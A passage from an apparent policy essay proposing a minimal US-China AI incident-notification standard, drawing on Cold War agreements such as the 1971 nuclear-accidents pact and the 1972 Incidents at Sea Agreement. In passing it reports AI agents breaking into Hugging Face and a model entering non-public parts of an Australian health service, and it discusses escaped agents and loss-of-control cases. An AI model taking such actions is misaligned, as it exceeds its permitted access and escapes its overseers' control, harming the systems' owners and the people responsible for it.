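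If each government decides for itself which incidents are serious, neither has to accept the other's definition, but both can keep embarrassing incidents to themselves. A right to request an explanation would help. The Vienna Document of 1990, which covered most of Europe as well as the United States and the Soviet Union, gave countries that right when another's unusual military activity worried them, and required a reply within 48 hours. That would be far too slow for a jammed radar, but the principle is sound. The government replying wouldn't have to agree that the incident was serious, only that the other government thought so.

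### Does trust or method come first?

Sun and Xiao both emphasize politics. In her reply to Sisson, Xiao describes mutual trust as the only viable way forward. The security dilemma explains why she thinks so. If country A makes its missile-warning software faster to protect itself, country B sees A getting better at fighting a nuclear war. A list of definitions doesn't change that, and B may suspect that A wants the list to learn about B's systems.

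In her September article, Xiao calls the main obstacles "less technical than political". Experts from the two countries already discuss many of the technical questions, but official progress needs at least some mutual confidence. She recommends that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, and that researchers be able to meet without worrying about their next visa.

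But she doesn't think the technical work has to wait until the politics improve. In her reply, she treats Sisson's methods of ranking risks as a possible way to start moving beyond the security dilemma. By September, she saw room for agreement on incident reporting and risk classification "even amid strategic competition", and suggested a joint technical group that meets regularly.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends starting with a modest exchange of technical practices that requires no negotiation and leaves export controls out of the discussion. It also recommends that both countries send senior officials together with technical experts, because a meeting in Geneva stalled in 2024. A commentary on the website China-US Focus describes the aim of cooperation as "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of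 miscalculation".

Recent events partly support this second view. In early September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the capabilities of American models, but the two governments still agreed on the channel within weeks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. Xiao had warned against such timing, yet the leaders still reached an understanding on military AI. However, both agreements are short and general, and nobody has shown that the two governments can agree on detailed definitions.

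### What the Cold War agreements show

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, judges the September agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so reduces the risk of accidental escalation. She argues that it isn't arms control, since it limits nobody's AI and has no means of enforcement or verification. The United States and the Soviet Union had several confidence-building measures, and the record of these measures suggests that a common standard can be quite short.

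The closest model is a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each side promised to notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. They also promised to report unidentified objects detected by their missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create such a risk. The agreement had no scale of severity, and neither side had to establish the cause before notifying the other. Jiang's three descriptions for an AI hotline are almost the same as the three in this agreement.

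In 1972, the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules for encounters at sea, after years of their ships shadowing and sometimes colliding with each other. The agreement banned simulated attacks, had naval attachés exchange information about collisions, and provided for a yearly review. The Soviet side wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the Americans refused, so the agreement only required captains to stay well clear and let them judge the distance. American officials later reported far fewer dangerous incidents. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in 1985, but in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

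The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement less than three weeks after the United States began to mine North Vietnamese ports that Soviet ships used. So the two governments didn't need much trust at the start, though they did need to meet repeatedly. Their admirals continued the yearly reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The American and Soviet navies had a big advantage over anyone writing rules for AI because each could see what the other's ships did. Swedish monitors detected radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl accident before Moscow had announced anything. An AI agent that escapes from a Chinese or American laboratory gives off no radiation for other countries to detect, so a government has a better chance of keeping the escape secret. CNAS has suggested an agreement on autonomous military systems modelled on the naval one. Such an agreement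 would work best for visible actions, such as approaching ships or jamming radars.

#### The record between Washington and Beijing

The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. Their 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement provides for regular talks on safety at sea and in the air, but it didn't prevent a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane from colliding in 2001. China suspended the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

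Godek and Elmgren still take it as a model in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when its meetings are regular, its scope is narrow and both see some value in it. The suspension suggests that the meetings should also attract so little attention that neither government gains much by cancelling them.

Hotlines have worked less well. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says in the AsiaOne report that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days or longer. That would be too slow if leaders had only minutes to judge an AI incident.

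The United States divides responsibility for AI among several agencies, whereas China handles it within its foreign ministry's arms control department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise what happens next, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". Xiao sees a gap in both countries between the companies and universities that understand advanced AI and the officials who have to manage a crisis. She would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and later set up something more formal.

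### The least they would have to share

To use the channel well, the two governments need to agree on when to send a message, what to put in it, and how to change these rules, even if they don't rank every AI risk the same way.

The threshold for notification could follow the 1971 agreement. Each government would notify the other when an AI system may have contributed to an event that the other could mistake for an attack, or that could still cause deaths or serious damage in the other's country. Only the second condition depends on the word "serious", so the two sides would have to agree on a few examples of what it covers.

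Such a threshold would cover some real cases and miss others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the second half of the threshold would have applied while they might have reached Chinese systems, but not after somebody had contained them. EconoTimes reports that another OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service in June. Washington would have no duty to tell Beijing about that, and a channel between the two countries would not help Australia. The called-off boarding of the Chinese ship would also go unreported unless China had noticed the aircraft. These omissions would make it harder to learn from near misses, but governments would probably break a rule that required them to disclose such incidents.

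A much lower threshold would send too many reports through the channel. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience recorded about ten loss-of-control cases a day in July, most of them harmless. If the two governments reported every such case, the officers on duty would soon stop reading the messages carefully.

The message itself could have five fields. Here is what A might send after its drone jams the radar of B's ship:

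| Field | After ten minutes | After six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One of our drones jammed a ship's radar at 18:40, at this position | The same; the jamming lasted four minutes |
| Status | Under investigation | Accidental |
| Is it still going on? | No, we have recalled the drone | No, and we have grounded all drones of this type |
| Known harm | Unknown | Twelve deaths, according to B |
| Next message | Within six hours | Within a week |

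The status field could offer four choices: accidental, unauthorised, outside interference, and under investigation. The first three roughly correspond to Sun's technical flaws, a government's own people and nonstate actors. The field doesn't need a "deliberate" option, because a government that attacks on purpose won't fill in the form honestly. B can gauge the urgency from the third and fifth fields. The fourth records the harm in plain numbers, so the two sides don't have to agree on levels first.

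A short form with fixed choices might also shorten the delay Freeman describes. An officer in Beijing can't decide alone how China should explain itself to the United States, but the leadership could authorise the officer in advance to tick "under investigation" and give a position. Chinese operators of critical infrastructure must already report cyber incidents to the authorities within an hour, so the facts may reach Beijing quickly enough.

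The two sides would need to practise exchanging notices. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour with harmless texts, so they would soon notice a broken line or an absent operator. Washington and Beijing could exchange a test notice every week, and each could publish how often the other confirmed it within ten minutes.

The two governments could revise the standard at meetings modelled on the yearly naval reviews. Each would bring the messages it had received and a list of events it thought the other should have reported. If the same kind of event appeared on both lists, they would add it to the standard's examples. If one side kept sending notices that the other considered trivial, they would remove that kind of event from the examples. Because AI changes much faster than warships, it would be better to meet twice a year, and the examples should lapse after two years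 unless both governments renew them.
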